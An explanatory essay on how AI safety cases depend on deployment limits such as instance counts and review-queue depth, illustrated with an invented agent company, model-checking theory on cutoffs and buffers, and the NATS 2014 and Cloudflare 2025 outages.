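# Revalidating AI safety cases when deployment limits are raised

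## What a safety case promises and the limits it assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run in a stated way and setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries followed, mostly after their own disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after King's Cross and Clapham, and high-rise housing after Grenfell Tower. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. They also quote the definition in UK Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a justification that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment".

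A company that sells the work of AI agents sets limits on how many instances it runs, how many items can wait for a human reviewer, and how many messages a buffer can hold between components. An instance is one running copy of an AI system, and many instances may share the same model. Operators raise these limits as customers arrive, which changes the system's operating environment. A safety case contains guarantees, which are specific claims that a bad outcome cannot happen, or happens no more often than a stated rate. Revalidation means checking whether each guarantee still holds under the new limits, and renewing the evidence where it does not carry over.

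### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's worked sketch, the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims which, if all true, imply it. The evidence (test results, expert reports, forecasts) supports those claims. The scope is the range of conditions under which the safety case holds.

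Operating limits belong to the scope of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to contain a detailed specification of the system and how people will access it, a list of the changes that the case already covers and of those that call for an updated case, and any further assumptions, such as an expiry date. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tooling, and requires a new case once the system has used up that allowance. A cap on the number of instances is the same sort of condition. The sketch also has an AI assistant flag suspected violations to "a member of staff". If the argument depends on someone reading those flags, the number that person can read in a day is also part of the scope, even if nobody wrote it down.

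Later work is more explicit that a safety case depends on the limits it assumes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies by Lee, Zhu and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO, gives a separate category to claims that hold only inside defined operating boundaries. It also found that at most a tenth of the studies tied claims to monitoring and governance after deployment, which is when limits tend to change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording how the system can change over the period that the safety claim covers. A growth plan would belong in that record. The strictest version is in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, in which running outside the certified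 operating domain voids every guarantee further down the chain. Its example is a hospital robot that can steer through a crowded corridor but is not allowed to do so at certain hours. If it does so during those hours, the guarantees lapse even if it steers well.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The purpose of a given case is also not always clear. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. If a company did not use a safety case when deciding to deploy a model, it probably will not use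 the case when deciding whether to double the deployment.

### An invented company

The company in the following example and all its numbers are invented, but the kind of agent is realistic. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists refund disputes and account changes, handled by customer-facing agents, among the straightforward tasks that firms might scale up by narrowing what the agents may do.

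The company runs 40 instances of an agent that edits customer accounts. Each instance takes 1,000 actions a day and sends 3 an hour to human review, for totals of 40,000 actions a day and 120 reviews an hour. Twelve reviewers take an average of 5 minutes per item. The queue depth, meaning the largest number of items allowed to wait for a reviewer, is 60. When the queue is full, the agents pause.

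The company's safety case contains three claims.

| | Claim | Rests on | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No two instances ever edit the same account at once | Proof | A model check up to 40 instances |
| B | A reviewer deals with a flagged action within about 30 minutes, at average speed | Capacity | 12 reviewers, 5 minutes an item, at most 60 waiting |
| C | Unflagged serious errors occur at most once in 100 million actions, with 95% confidence | Measurement | 300 million test actions without one |

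All three might appear in the same report in the same confident tone, but the support for each is quite different, and so is how each depends on limits.

### Claim A: proof

Suppose an account holds £50 in credit. One instance reads the balance to add a £20 refund, and another reads it a moment later to add £10. The first saves £70, then the second overwrites it with £60. The customer has lost £20, and no component has reported a fault. Database engineers call this a lost update. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced one in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

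Faults of this kind depend on timing, so a system can pass many tests and still contain one. Engineers can also look for these faults with a model checker. They write a model of the design and a property that should be true in every state the system can reach. A state is a snapshot of everything relevant: what each instance is doing, who holds which account, and which messages are waiting. *Specula* (2026), a paper on automating this work, uses the usual term "invariant" for such a property, such as "No two instances hold the same account."

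The checker starts from the initial state, generates every state reachable in one step, tests each against the invariant, and repeats this from each new state. If a state violates the invariant, the checker prints the steps that led to it. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, it has proved the invariant for that model under every possible order of steps.

The search needs fixed limits to finish, though. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) introduced TLC, a model checker that engineers still use, with a small example that has any number of processors, an unspecified whole number N, and message queues of any length. An exhaustive search of that design would never end, because adding another processor or message always gives another state to visit. The paper therefore uses three processors, sets N to 5, and limits queues to three messages.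 This makes the number of states finite, so the checker can visit them all.

A design with a finite number of states can still have too many to check one by one. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent designs coordination rules for groups of other agents, and TLC checks the result. The simplest designs use only locks, which let one agent at a time use a shared resource, and have as many locks as agents. Two families of these designs had 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven, or nearly eight to the power of the number of agents. TLC checked the largest in about a minute, but if the number of states kept growing at that rate, forty agents would have about 10^36, too many for any computer to visit individually.

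A check at 40 instances can be believable because the company's instances are identical. Suppose that each one is idle, waiting for an account, or editing one. If the instances are distinguishable, there are 3^40 possible combinations, about 12 billion billion. If it doesn't matter which instance is which, only the number doing each activity matters, and there are 861 ways to divide 40 instances among three activities. TLC has an option for this called symmetry, which the tutorial page *TLC Configuration* describes. A realistic model would track more than three activities, and the saving is rarely this large, but the example shows how somebody could have done the check honestly.

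In these searches, a bound on a queue can be either a constraint or an invariant, and the success message is the same for both, so an outside reader cannot tell from that message which was used. In the example from Yu and colleagues, the bound is a constraint. When a queue grows past three messages, the checker does not explore onward from that state, so what might happen with longer queues stays unexamined. Xia and colleagues make the bound an invariant, so a design that could ever exceed it fails the check. A pass therefore also shows that the modelled queue never grows past the bound.

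A person can prove a result for any number of processors at once, but the work is slow. Before building TLC, some of its developers had spent two person-years on one hardware protocol, producing a 1,900-line specification and about 6,000 lines of proof. Most teams check a fixed size instead, and no general procedure can decide for every design whether the result holds at all larger sizes. Xia and colleagues write that outside the bounds "the guarantee is incomplete".

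A running system can also behave differently from the model that was checked. Xia and colleagues gave their verified rules to real language-model agents as instructions, with software that enforced the locks but left the order of steps to the agents. The agents never broke a lock, but they sometimes took the steps out of order. As a result, 8.8% of runs with one of the two language models ended with the agents stuck, even though the checker had ruled out deadlock in every design. For the invented company, Claim A therefore needs locks enforced in software, because telling the agents to take turns would not be enough.

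### Claim C: measurement

No model checker can show that a language model will not make a serious mistake about a customer's account, because nobody has an exact model of how the language model chooses its words and actions. The company therefore ran 300 million test actions, found no unflagged serious errors, and calculated how high the true error rate could be without making that result too unlikely.

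If each action goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*pn*). Setting this equal to 5% gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *n* at 300 million, the bound is one in 100 million. The rule also works for much smaller samples. Khan ran one of his safeguards through 120 live sessions in which agents had to withdraw earlier plans, saw no failures, and reported an upper bound of 2.5%, which is 3/120.

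Unlike Claim A, Claim C permits the bad outcome and gives only a rate for it. It also assumes that the test actions resemble live ones, that someone was able to recognise a serious error when it occurred, and that errors do not cluster. The arithmetic cannot establish any of these assumptions. The rate is also per action, so it does not account for how many actions the company takes in a year.

### Claim B: capacity

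Claim B can be checked by division alone. Twelve reviewers who each take 5 minutes per item can handle 144 items an hour, and the agents send 120. Utilisation, the rate at which items arrive divided by the maximum rate at which reviewers can handle them, is therefore about 83%, so the reviewers keep up.

Reviewers who keep up on average can still fall behind during a burst of flags, and the queue depth limits how long an item then waits. An item that takes the sixtieth and last place has to wait for sixty reviews to finish, which takes 25 minutes at 144 an hour. Its own review takes 5 more. The "about 30 minutes" in Claim B is the sum of these two times, so the guarantee depends on the limit of 60 as well as on the number of reviewers and their speed. The pause rule enforces that limit by preventing a burst of flags from making the queue longer.

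The words "at average speed" are also necessary, because a run of difficult cases or two reviewers off sick will push some items past half an hour even if no one has changed a limit.

### Safety conditions and capacity settings

A limit that a guarantee depends on, so that exceeding it removes the support for the guarantee, is a safety condition. A limit that exists only for reasons of cost, speed or hardware, and that no guarantee depends on, is a capacity setting. The company's configuration file might contain these lines:

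```
instances: 40
review_queue_depth: 60
log_batch_size: 500
```

The first line is the size at which the model check behind Claim A stopped, and the second sets the half hour in Claim B. The third sets how many log entries the system writes to disk at a time. We assume no claim depends on the third line, so an engineer can change it without telling anyone. The file doesn't show which values the claims depend on. All three are whole numbers after a colon, and anyone with permission to edit one can edit the others.

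The checker also has a configuration file. *TLC Configuration* gives the form of the line as "CONSTANT N = 3", and the company's version would have 40 in place of 3. That 40 is the top of the verified range, the values covered by a proof, test or measurement. The 40 in the deployment file is the highest value the system is allowed to reach. The two match because people, probably in different departments, typed the same number into both files, and no mechanism keeps them equal.

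A published example shows how easily deployed settings can differ from verified ones. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a scheme for keeping shared documents consistent among AI agents. It reports a TLC check that two agents never hold modified copies of the same document at once, using three agents and a staleness limit of 3 (the staleness limit caps how out of date an agent's copy may become). But the paper's sample configuration sets `max_stale_steps=5`, directly below a server address and a strategy name, where it looks like a tuning option. The simulations use four agents. The paper acknowledges the gap and presents the claim that the properties would hold with ten agents as a belief, not a verified result. None of this proves that anything is broken, and a staleness limit of 5 may simply give a weaker guarantee than a limit of 3. But a developer who copies the sample is outside the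 verified range from the first day.

British nuclear law makes operators do the sorting. Licence Condition 23, enforced by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires the safety case to identify "the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety". Sites call these different things, such as operating rules or technical specifications. Whatever the name, ONR guidance tells inspectors to look at how the operator derived each limit and how it reflects the assumptions of the safety case. A reviewer could apply the same test to the configuration file above by asking where each number came from and which claim would lose its support if the number were different.

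Sorting the limits that are safety conditions from those that are not is worth the trouble because it lets most changes through quickly. The nuclear regulator required EDF Energy Nuclear Generation, the operator of Britain's working reactors, to get approval for a change to any previously approved operating rule, however little it mattered for nuclear safety. ONR's *Review of regulation under licence condition 23* (2016) concluded that this had created unnecessary work for both sides. A software company changes its settings far more often than a power station does, and engineers who had to defend every change to a log batch would soon stop reading the forms.

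The business side of the invented company now wants 80 instances and a queue depth of 600. Both limits are safety conditions, so the existing support for Claims A and B does not cover the new values. The claims might still be true at those values, but the configuration file will accept them whether or not that is the case.

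## Finding every limit the guarantee depends on

Before the invented company can decide on 80 instances and a queue of 600, somebody has to find every number that its three claims depend on. The configuration file is a poor place to start, because it leaves out any numbers that sit in software libraries or on the staff rota. It works better to start from the claims:

1. For each claim, write down every number that its support used. For a proof, these are usually the constants in the checker's configuration file, though some proofs hold at any size. For a measurement, they are the settings under which the tests ran. For a capacity claim, they are the terms of the division, including the number of people.
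2. For each number, find what keeps the live system to it. This may be a line of configuration, a fixed size in the code, a supplier's default or a shift pattern. Sometimes nothing does.
3. Search in the other direction too. Follow one piece of work through the live system, note every fixed size it meets, and ask which claim would fail if that space ran out. This finds limits that the proof or the tests left out.
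4. Record five values for each limit: designed, coded, verified, in use and requested.

The designed value is the largest number the designers meant the system to support. The coded value is the number the running software enforces, which may differ. The verified value is the top of the verified range. The value in use is the highest the live system has reached, and the requested value is what somebody now wants.

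The developers of seL4 have to keep the coded and verified values apart. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and its developers have proved properties of its code. *Verified Configurations* lists the seven platforms that have proofs. The software can run in many more configurations, because proving takes longer than programming. One build option blocks any other option that would undermine the proofs, but the developers warn in seL4's list of settings that switching it on does not mean you have a verified kernel.

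AI safety cases often state a limit without giving a number to record. Lee and colleagues give an example of a claim with operating limits, that a system is safe with text from internal sources when "authorised employees" use it, but the claim doesn't include the number of employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the same gap in a real case. The company's argument covered "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for its assumptions because its framework acknowledged that safety cases need many of them but did not specify them.

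The invented company's record might look like this. The designed values, the lock table and the session lengths are new details, also invented.

| Limit | Claim | Designed | Coded | Verified | In use | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | A | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Accounts locked at once | A | 100 | 64 | 40 | 37 | 80 |
| Items waiting for review | B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 35 | 600 |
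| Reviewers on shift (a minimum) | B | 12 | none | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Actions in one session | C | 50 | 200 | 50 | 44 | 50 |

The business side asked for two changes, but the record has three rows where the requested value is higher than the verified one. Nobody asked for more locks, but each instance can lock one account, so 80 instances may need 80 locks. Doubling the instances would also send the reviewers 240 items an hour, when they can handle 144. The half hour in Claim B would still hold as long as the queue depth stayed at 60, because the agents pause when the queue is full. But the agents would then be paused for much of the day, which is presumably why the business side also wants a queue of 600.

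### How limits escape the list

The 64 in the second row comes from a preallocated table. Programmers often reserve memory for a fixed number of entries when a program starts, because this is faster than allocating more later and stops a fault from using all the memory. The company's agents lock accounts through a library that reserves 64 entries. Another team wrote the library for its own purposes and thought 64 was plenty. An engineer reading the agents' code sees only a call that takes a lock, and would have to open the library to find the limit.

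The model check behind Claim A doesn't help here because the model leaves out the lock table. In the model, an instance that tries to take a free lock always gets it. This omission is harmless with 40 instances, which can never need more than 40 of the table's 64 entries, but 80 instances could need more than 64. The company could rerun the check at 80 instances and get a pass, and the live system could still run out of locks. Only the third step of the procedure would find this problem.

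Other limits are defaults that the company never chose. The tests behind Claim C used sessions of up to 50 actions, so the measurement covers only sessions up to that length. The software that runs the live agents allows 200, its supplier's default, which the company never changed. The longest live session so far is 44 actions. If customers bring longer tasks, sessions could pass 50 without anyone requesting a higher limit. A supplier can also change a default in an update. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a worked example in which a company called RobotCorp lists what its safety case relies on but does not itself assure, such as the base AI agent "as supplied" and the company's own corporate functions. Such a list is a good place to look for defaults set by others.

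Staffing limits are the easiest to miss because they aren't in any code. No software prevents the company from running a shift with ten reviewers. Ten can handle 120 items an hour, exactly the rate at which items arrive, so they couldn't clear a backlog. An item that took the last place in a full queue would then need 35 minutes instead of 30, with no change to the configuration file. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, reached a limit of this kind when its cars sent requests for help faster than remote staff could answer them.

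Air traffic control depends on staffing limits too. *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the report of an official enquiry, describes a rule that British controllers may work for at most 90 minutes without a break. Planners in Europe also assign take-off slots so that no sector of airspace gets more aircraft than it can handle, a number that depends partly on who is at work. Both limits were well known, but the enquiry also found one that nobody had written down. NATS, the air traffic control company, recovered quickly from its 2014 failure partly because several senior people happened to be on site, which "possibly owed more to accident than design".

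### The air traffic control failure of 12 December 2014

Controllers at the NATS centre in Swanwick manage high-level air traffic over England and Wales. The computer system they used in 2014 had entered service in 2002. One part of it, the System Flight Server, sent flight information to the controllers' workstations. It gave every controller and supervisor role its own identifier so that each workstation received the right data. The designers allowed for 193 civil and military roles in total, of which at most 151 could be civil.

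In one place, the code checked the total number of roles against 151 instead of 193. The mistake may have dated from 1994, and it did no harm while the total stayed low. On 11 December 2014, NATS added military controller roles, and the number in use reached 153 for the first time.

This was not enough to cause a failure, because the faulty check ran only when a workstation tried to enter Watching Mode, in which it displays a copy of another workstation's data. NATS had used this mode for training and decided in 1998 that operations didn't need it. Removing the code would probably have taken several person-years, so NATS left it in place and told controllers not to use the mode. But the button for the mode was next to two that controllers did use, and they pressed it by accident several times a week. One controller had done so earlier on 12 December, without any effect.

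At 14:44 a workstation again requested Watching Mode. The server built a list of all the roles in use, found that its 153 entries exceeded the limit of 151, and raised an error. It was designed to shut down on such an error, because a mismatch between a server and a workstation might give a controller wrong data. A standby server took over. Workstations automatically resent unfinished commands after a switch, which is sensible if the first server has a hardware fault. Here the unfinished command was the request for Watching Mode, so the standby server ran the same code on the same request, raised the same error and shut down too.

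Controllers switched to manual methods, and NATS stopped departures from the London airports and from European airports whose flights would enter the affected airspace. Engineers had one server working again by 15:49, but the last restriction stayed in place until 20:30. NATS counted 14,863 minutes of delay across 353 flights, roughly the same as on a day of bad weather. Airlines also cancelled about 150 flights, and up to 20 more diverted. NATS estimated that the disruption directly affected 65,000 passengers, and that knock-on delays may have brought the total to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. The system was designed to give up service in order to protect the guarantee that aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or five miles apart horizontally, and the enquiry found no evidence that any had come closer.

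The response also showed how hard it can be to get a correct value for the "in use" column. At 19:36, engineers told the manager in charge of the operational response that 142 roles were active, below the limit of 151. At 20:45 they corrected this to 153. By then NATS had lifted every restriction, so for at least fifteen minutes pressing one wrong button could have brought both servers down again under normal traffic. The manager ordered staff to close seven roles immediately and had someone watch the count from then on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends recording several details for each assumption that operators monitor, including the signal they use, how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to settle the matter. For each value in the "in use" column, the company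 should at least record which counter it came from and when someone last read it.

### Why the tests missed it

The supplier's acceptance tests, reported in 1999, used more than 130 roles but fewer than 151. Some included Watching Mode, and none crashed the server. NATS also had a test laboratory with 83 workstations, about half as many as the live centre. Testers could reach all 193 roles there, but only in an arrangement that didn't resemble real traffic. They preferred a more realistic one with 141 controller roles and 5 supervisor roles, which kept the total at 146, below the critical number of 151.

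Walmsley and colleagues thought that testing the whole system was unlikely to find a fault like this. Each workstation had five modes, and trying every combination of modes across the workstations, at one second each, would have taken about a hundred years, even without varying the flights, the weather or the layout of the airspace. They thought it more sensible to look for such faults in individual software modules.

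But the module had passed its own tests. It was a shared utility, described as returning the workstations controlling "ANY" role. It stored them in a list whose maximum length was the civil limit, but the programmers had defined that length in a different module, under a name that didn't indicate it was the civil limit. Seven roles were enough to exercise every decision in the code, so tests could reach 100% coverage without coming near 151. The enquiry suggested that the mistake might have arisen because the software grew out of an American system that had no military controllers. In 1996, NATS had fixed a similar fault that also brought down both servers. That fault was in the same group of modules, but the enquiry found no sign that anyone had then reviewed the rest of the group.

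A commentator in The Conversation was more critical, comparing the fault to those that first-year programming students learn to avoid. He or she argued that static analysis, which examines code without running it, could have found the fault even in the 1990s. The enquiry panel wrote only that modern static analysis might have found it, depending on how well the tools followed links between modules. The commentator also pointed out that the panel included NATS's own head of operations, but accepted that a thorough analysis needed people who knew the system.

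### What a record of limits would have shown

Suppose NATS had kept a record of the five values and checked it on 10 December. The designed value was 193. The verified value was 146 in the usual laboratory arrangement and below 151 in the acceptance tests. The requested value was 153, well below the designed value but higher than anyone was known to have tested. That would have been a reason to set up 153 roles in the laboratory and rerun the existing tests, including those with Watching Mode. With the fault in place, those tests should have brought down both servers.

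The record would probably not have revealed the fault. Anyone filling in the coded value from the design documents would have written 193. To write 151, they would have had to trace the check into the module that defined the list, and by then they would have found the mistake anyway. The record also would not have pointed to Watching Mode, and a test with 153 roles but without Watching Mode would have missed this failure.

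The enquiry judged it unrealistic to expect the release process to have prevented the failure. The process was thorough, with about 80 supporting documents including the safety case, and nobody knew the fault existed. This judgement seems too generous, because someone could have noticed that 153 roles was more than 146 without knowing about the fault. However, a busy manager could easily have approved seven extra roles without much scrutiny in a system designed for 193, and a record would help only if someone had to act on it.

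Whoever filled it in would also have needed the evidence. NATS's standards required it to keep test results for software in use, but the results for this module were missing when the enquiry began, and retrieving them from the United States took several weeks. A verified value should therefore be recorded with the location of its evidence, so that others can check it.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

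Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and protects them from attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of "features", the traits of a request it uses to predict this. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that the software reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60.

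At 11:05 that morning, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query did not specify a database, so it began to return duplicate rows from a second one, and the file grew past 200 features. (Prince also writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would not take it past 200, so one of these figures must be imprecise.) The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software could not handle a file that large and crashed. From 11:28, visitors to many sites saw error pages.

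The engineers were updating the database in stages, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the team suspect an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all services were back to normal at 17:06.

Cloudflare was also still running an older version of the software. With the same file, that version returned no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with bot-blocking rules blocked many real visitors.

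NATS and Cloudflare both seemed to have plenty of room. NATS was 40 roles short of its designed limit, and Cloudflare was using less than a third of its 200-feature limit. In both cases the software stopped outright when a number passed a maximum in the code, and the resulting error helped engineers find the cause the same day. NATS's system had more than two million lines of code, but engineers used its logs to find the right module within hours.

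A record of limits would have been much less use to Cloudflare. NATS had decided to add roles, so somebody could have compared that request with the verified value. At Cloudflare, the number of features rose as a side effect of a change to database permissions, and the engineers who made that change had no obvious reason to look up a limit in the bot detector. Cloudflare needed a check on the file itself and a slower way of sending files out. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explained that the company released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most of its own configuration changes in stages too, and a machine that received an unreadable file would keep using the previous one.

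Cloudflare's limit of 200 also shows the risk of sorting limits by their purpose. The company had chosen it to save memory and time, so an engineer might reasonably have called it a capacity setting. But much of the network depended on it because of what the code did when a file was too large. Someone therefore has to find out what happens when each limit in the record is exceeded. The invented company should check this for its lock library. If the program stops when an instance requests a 65th lock, the company will soon know. If the library releases the oldest lock to make room, two instances can edit the same account, possibly without any error in the logs.

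## Whether a proof for a smaller system covers a larger one

The model check behind Claim A covers every order of steps that 40 instances can take, but whether the result holds for 80 depends on the design. For some designs, checking three or four instances is enough to cover any number, while others pass with 15 instances and fail with 16. No general method can tell these apart for every design, although methods exist for many classes of design. The same problem arises with message buffers.

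### Checking every size at once

Computer scientists call the general question the parameterized model checking problem. Given the program that every instance runs and a property, such as "No two instances hold the same account," the problem is to determine whether the property holds for every number of instances, which is the parameter. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, define a solution as an algorithm that outputs "yes" if it does and "no" if it doesn't. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, had already proved that no such algorithm can work for all designs, even if each instance has a finite number of states.

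A computer built out of instances shows why. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a row of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt. Suppose that each instance stores the contents of one cell and can hand control to the instance on its left or right. Then N instances can imitate any Turing machine as long as it needs no more than N cells, and the system freezes if it needs another. The property "The imitated machine never halts" holds for every N exactly when the real machine never halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether it holds for every N would also solve Turing's problem. Any single N can be checked, at least in principle. But if the machine halts after using exactly 1,000 cells, the system passes at 999 instances and fails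 at 1,000.

The construction needs each instance to know its neighbours. Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder (2024) point out in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* that Apt and Kozen's proof also depends on the instances having identities and on their communication having a particular structure. If the instances are interchangeable and can communicate only in restricted ways, an algorithm may still exist.

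### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a number c such that, if the property holds with c instances, it holds with any larger number. (Some definitions require a check of every size up to c.) If a design has a known cutoff that is small enough to check, ordinary model checking shows whether the property holds at every size.

The classic example is Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi's result about token rings. The instances form a ring and pass a token around it in one direction, and the token carries no information. An instance may, for example, write to a shared file only while it has the token. Aminof and colleagues report that the cutoff for properties that compare two instances is 4, provided the property doesn't refer to exactly what happens in the next step.

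The number is small because the two instances in the property are affected only by whether the token passes directly from one to the other or goes through other instances first. Going through one other instance has the same effect as going through fifty. Rings of two, three and four instances therefore cover every case: no other instances between the two, others on one side, and others on both sides.

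Small changes to the design can remove the cutoff. If the token carries a single bit of information, the problem becomes undecidable again, even in a one-way ring.

The company's agents use locks instead of a token, and locks have cutoffs too. Jacobs and Sakr (2017), in *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, discuss a lock for shared data in which an instance may start to read only if no other instance is writing, and may start to write only if no other is reading or writing. For rules of this form, earlier work by Emerson and Vineet Kahlon gives a cutoff of k + 1 for properties of k instances, as long as the system can't deadlock. "No two instances write at once" is a property of two instances, so a check with three is enough. Ruling out deadlock can require a check with more instances, because the known cutoffs for deadlock grow with the size of the program.

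If the company's lock fits this pattern, the check at 40 was far larger than necessary and Claim A already holds at 80. But someone has to show that every instance runs the same program and that the rules depend only on whether any other instance is in a given state. A lock would not fit the pattern if its rules gave priority to the lowest-numbered instance or counted the locks in use.

*Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) reports cutoffs of between 2 and 5 for seven applications, including a lock service and a landing protocol that NASA proposed for small aircraft. With the cutoffs, the slowest check took 17 seconds. When the researchers instead kept increasing the number of instances, no check with more than 9 instances finished within half an hour. However, they chose applications that fitted their theory, so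 these numbers are a poor guide to what an arbitrary design needs.

It can also be hard to find out whether a design has a cutoff. In *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, Horn and Sangnier (2020) studied networks in which instances communicate in pairs. The cutoff in these networks is a size beyond which all the instances can always reach a final state together. An algorithm can decide whether such a size exists, but the time it needs can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials if one instance acts as a leader.

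Simpler designs make this much easier. Guillou and colleagues studied programs in which no state allows an instance both to send and to receive. For these programs, an algorithm can quickly decide whether a given state is reachable with any number of instances, in time polynomial in the size of the program. Without that restriction, the problem is so hard that there is no practical bound on the time. A company that expects to keep adding agents could therefore save a lot of work by adopting such restrictions early.

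### A protocol that fails only with 16 instances

Jaber and colleagues also built a protocol that can reach an error with 16 instances but not with 15. All the instances run the same program, which has only 11 states. When one sends a signal, all the others react at once.

1. One instance sends an opening signal and enters an inner cycle with three positions. All the others enter an outer cycle with five positions. Everyone starts at position 1.
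2. Any instance in the outer cycle can send an "advance" signal. The sender then drops out for good, and each remaining instance moves forward one position in its own cycle.
3. If there is an instance at outer position 5 while the inner instance is at position 3, the outer one can send a final signal that causes the error.

The outer cycle reaches position 5 after 4 advance signals, then after 9, then after 14.

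| Advance signals | Outer position | Inner position | Outer instances left if 16 started | Outer instances left if 15 started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 14 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The two positions first line up after 14 signals, and each signal uses up an instance. If the system started with 16 instances, one outer instance is left to send the final signal, but if it started with 15, none is left. A model checker would search every state of the 15-instance system and correctly report that none is an error.

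The number of instances at which the error first appears depends on the cycle lengths. If the lengths have no common factor, it is one more than their product. With cycles of 7 and 11, the error would first appear at 78 instances, so a design like this would pass a check at 40 and fail at 80.

The company's lock library might produce the same pattern as this protocol by accident. If the library releases the oldest lock whenever its 64-entry table is full, Claim A holds for up to 64 instances and fails at 65.

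### Larger buffers

A model check also needs a limit on each buffer, and the company might later want to raise that limit, say from 3 messages to 30.

In 1983 Daniel Brand and Pitro Zafiropulo showed why there can be no general rule for how large a buffer to check. Their machines each have a finite number of states and communicate through first-in-first-out channels, which deliver messages in the order they were sent. If the channels have no size limit, two machines and two channels can simulate any Turing machine. The symbols on the Turing machine's tape are sent as messages, with a mark to show where the head is. One machine sends them in order, and the other sends them back. On each trip, the machines change only the symbols next to the mark, according to the Turing machine's rules. Each machine stores only a few symbols at a time because the channels hold the rest. So no algorithm can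 decide, for every design, whether some buffer would be large enough to let a bad message through.

Some systems behave the same whatever the size of their buffers. Finkel and Lozes (2017), in *Synchronizability of Communicating Finite State Machines Is Not Decidable*, call such a system "slack elastic", where slack is the number of messages a channel can hold. An engineer could check a slack elastic system with very small buffers and then enlarge them freely.

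Synchronizability is a precise version of this idea. A system is synchronizable if it can send its messages in exactly the same sequences with unlimited buffers as with no buffers, when the receiver takes each message at the moment of sending. Samik Basu and Tevfik Bultan, sometimes with a co-author, published several papers from 2011 to 2016 that claimed a simple test for this. They argued that if buffers that hold one message add no new sequences, larger buffers won't either.

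Finkel and Lozes refuted this with an example of three machines. The version below has the same structure but is set in the invented company, where each pair of agents has its own channel.

To stop a refund, a fraud checker sends the payments agent two notices, "freeze this account" and then a case number, then tells a scheduler that it has finished. The scheduler tells the payments agent to process the account. The payments agent holds the refund if it reads the freeze notice first, but pays it if it reads the scheduler's message first.

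If each buffer holds one message, the fraud checker can't send the case number until the payments agent makes room by reading the freeze notice. The scheduler receives nothing until both messages are sent, so the payments agent has already read the freeze notice by the time the scheduler acts, and the refund never goes out. The same is true with no buffers.

With buffers of two, this order becomes possible:

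1. The fraud checker sends both notices, and they wait unread.
2. It tells the scheduler that it has finished.
3. The scheduler tells the payments agent to process the account.
4. The payments agent reads the scheduler's message first, because it arrived on a different channel, and pays the refund.

Every agent followed its rules, but the design relied on a full buffer to make the fraud checker wait, and the larger buffer removed that wait. If the fraud checker had ten notices to send instead of two, buffers of one to nine would all be safe and a buffer of ten would not. Finkel and Lozes point out that varying their example this way also refutes a related published claim that if behaviour is the same at two consecutive buffer sizes, it will be the same at the next. An engineer who raises a buffer one step at a time and watches for changes relies on much the same idea.

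The company could fix this design by making the fraud checker wait until the payments agent confirms that it has read the freeze notice. The order would then be safe at any buffer size. Giving the payments agent a single queue for all incoming messages would also prevent this failure, but Finkel and Lozes found a different example in which the test fails even with single queues.

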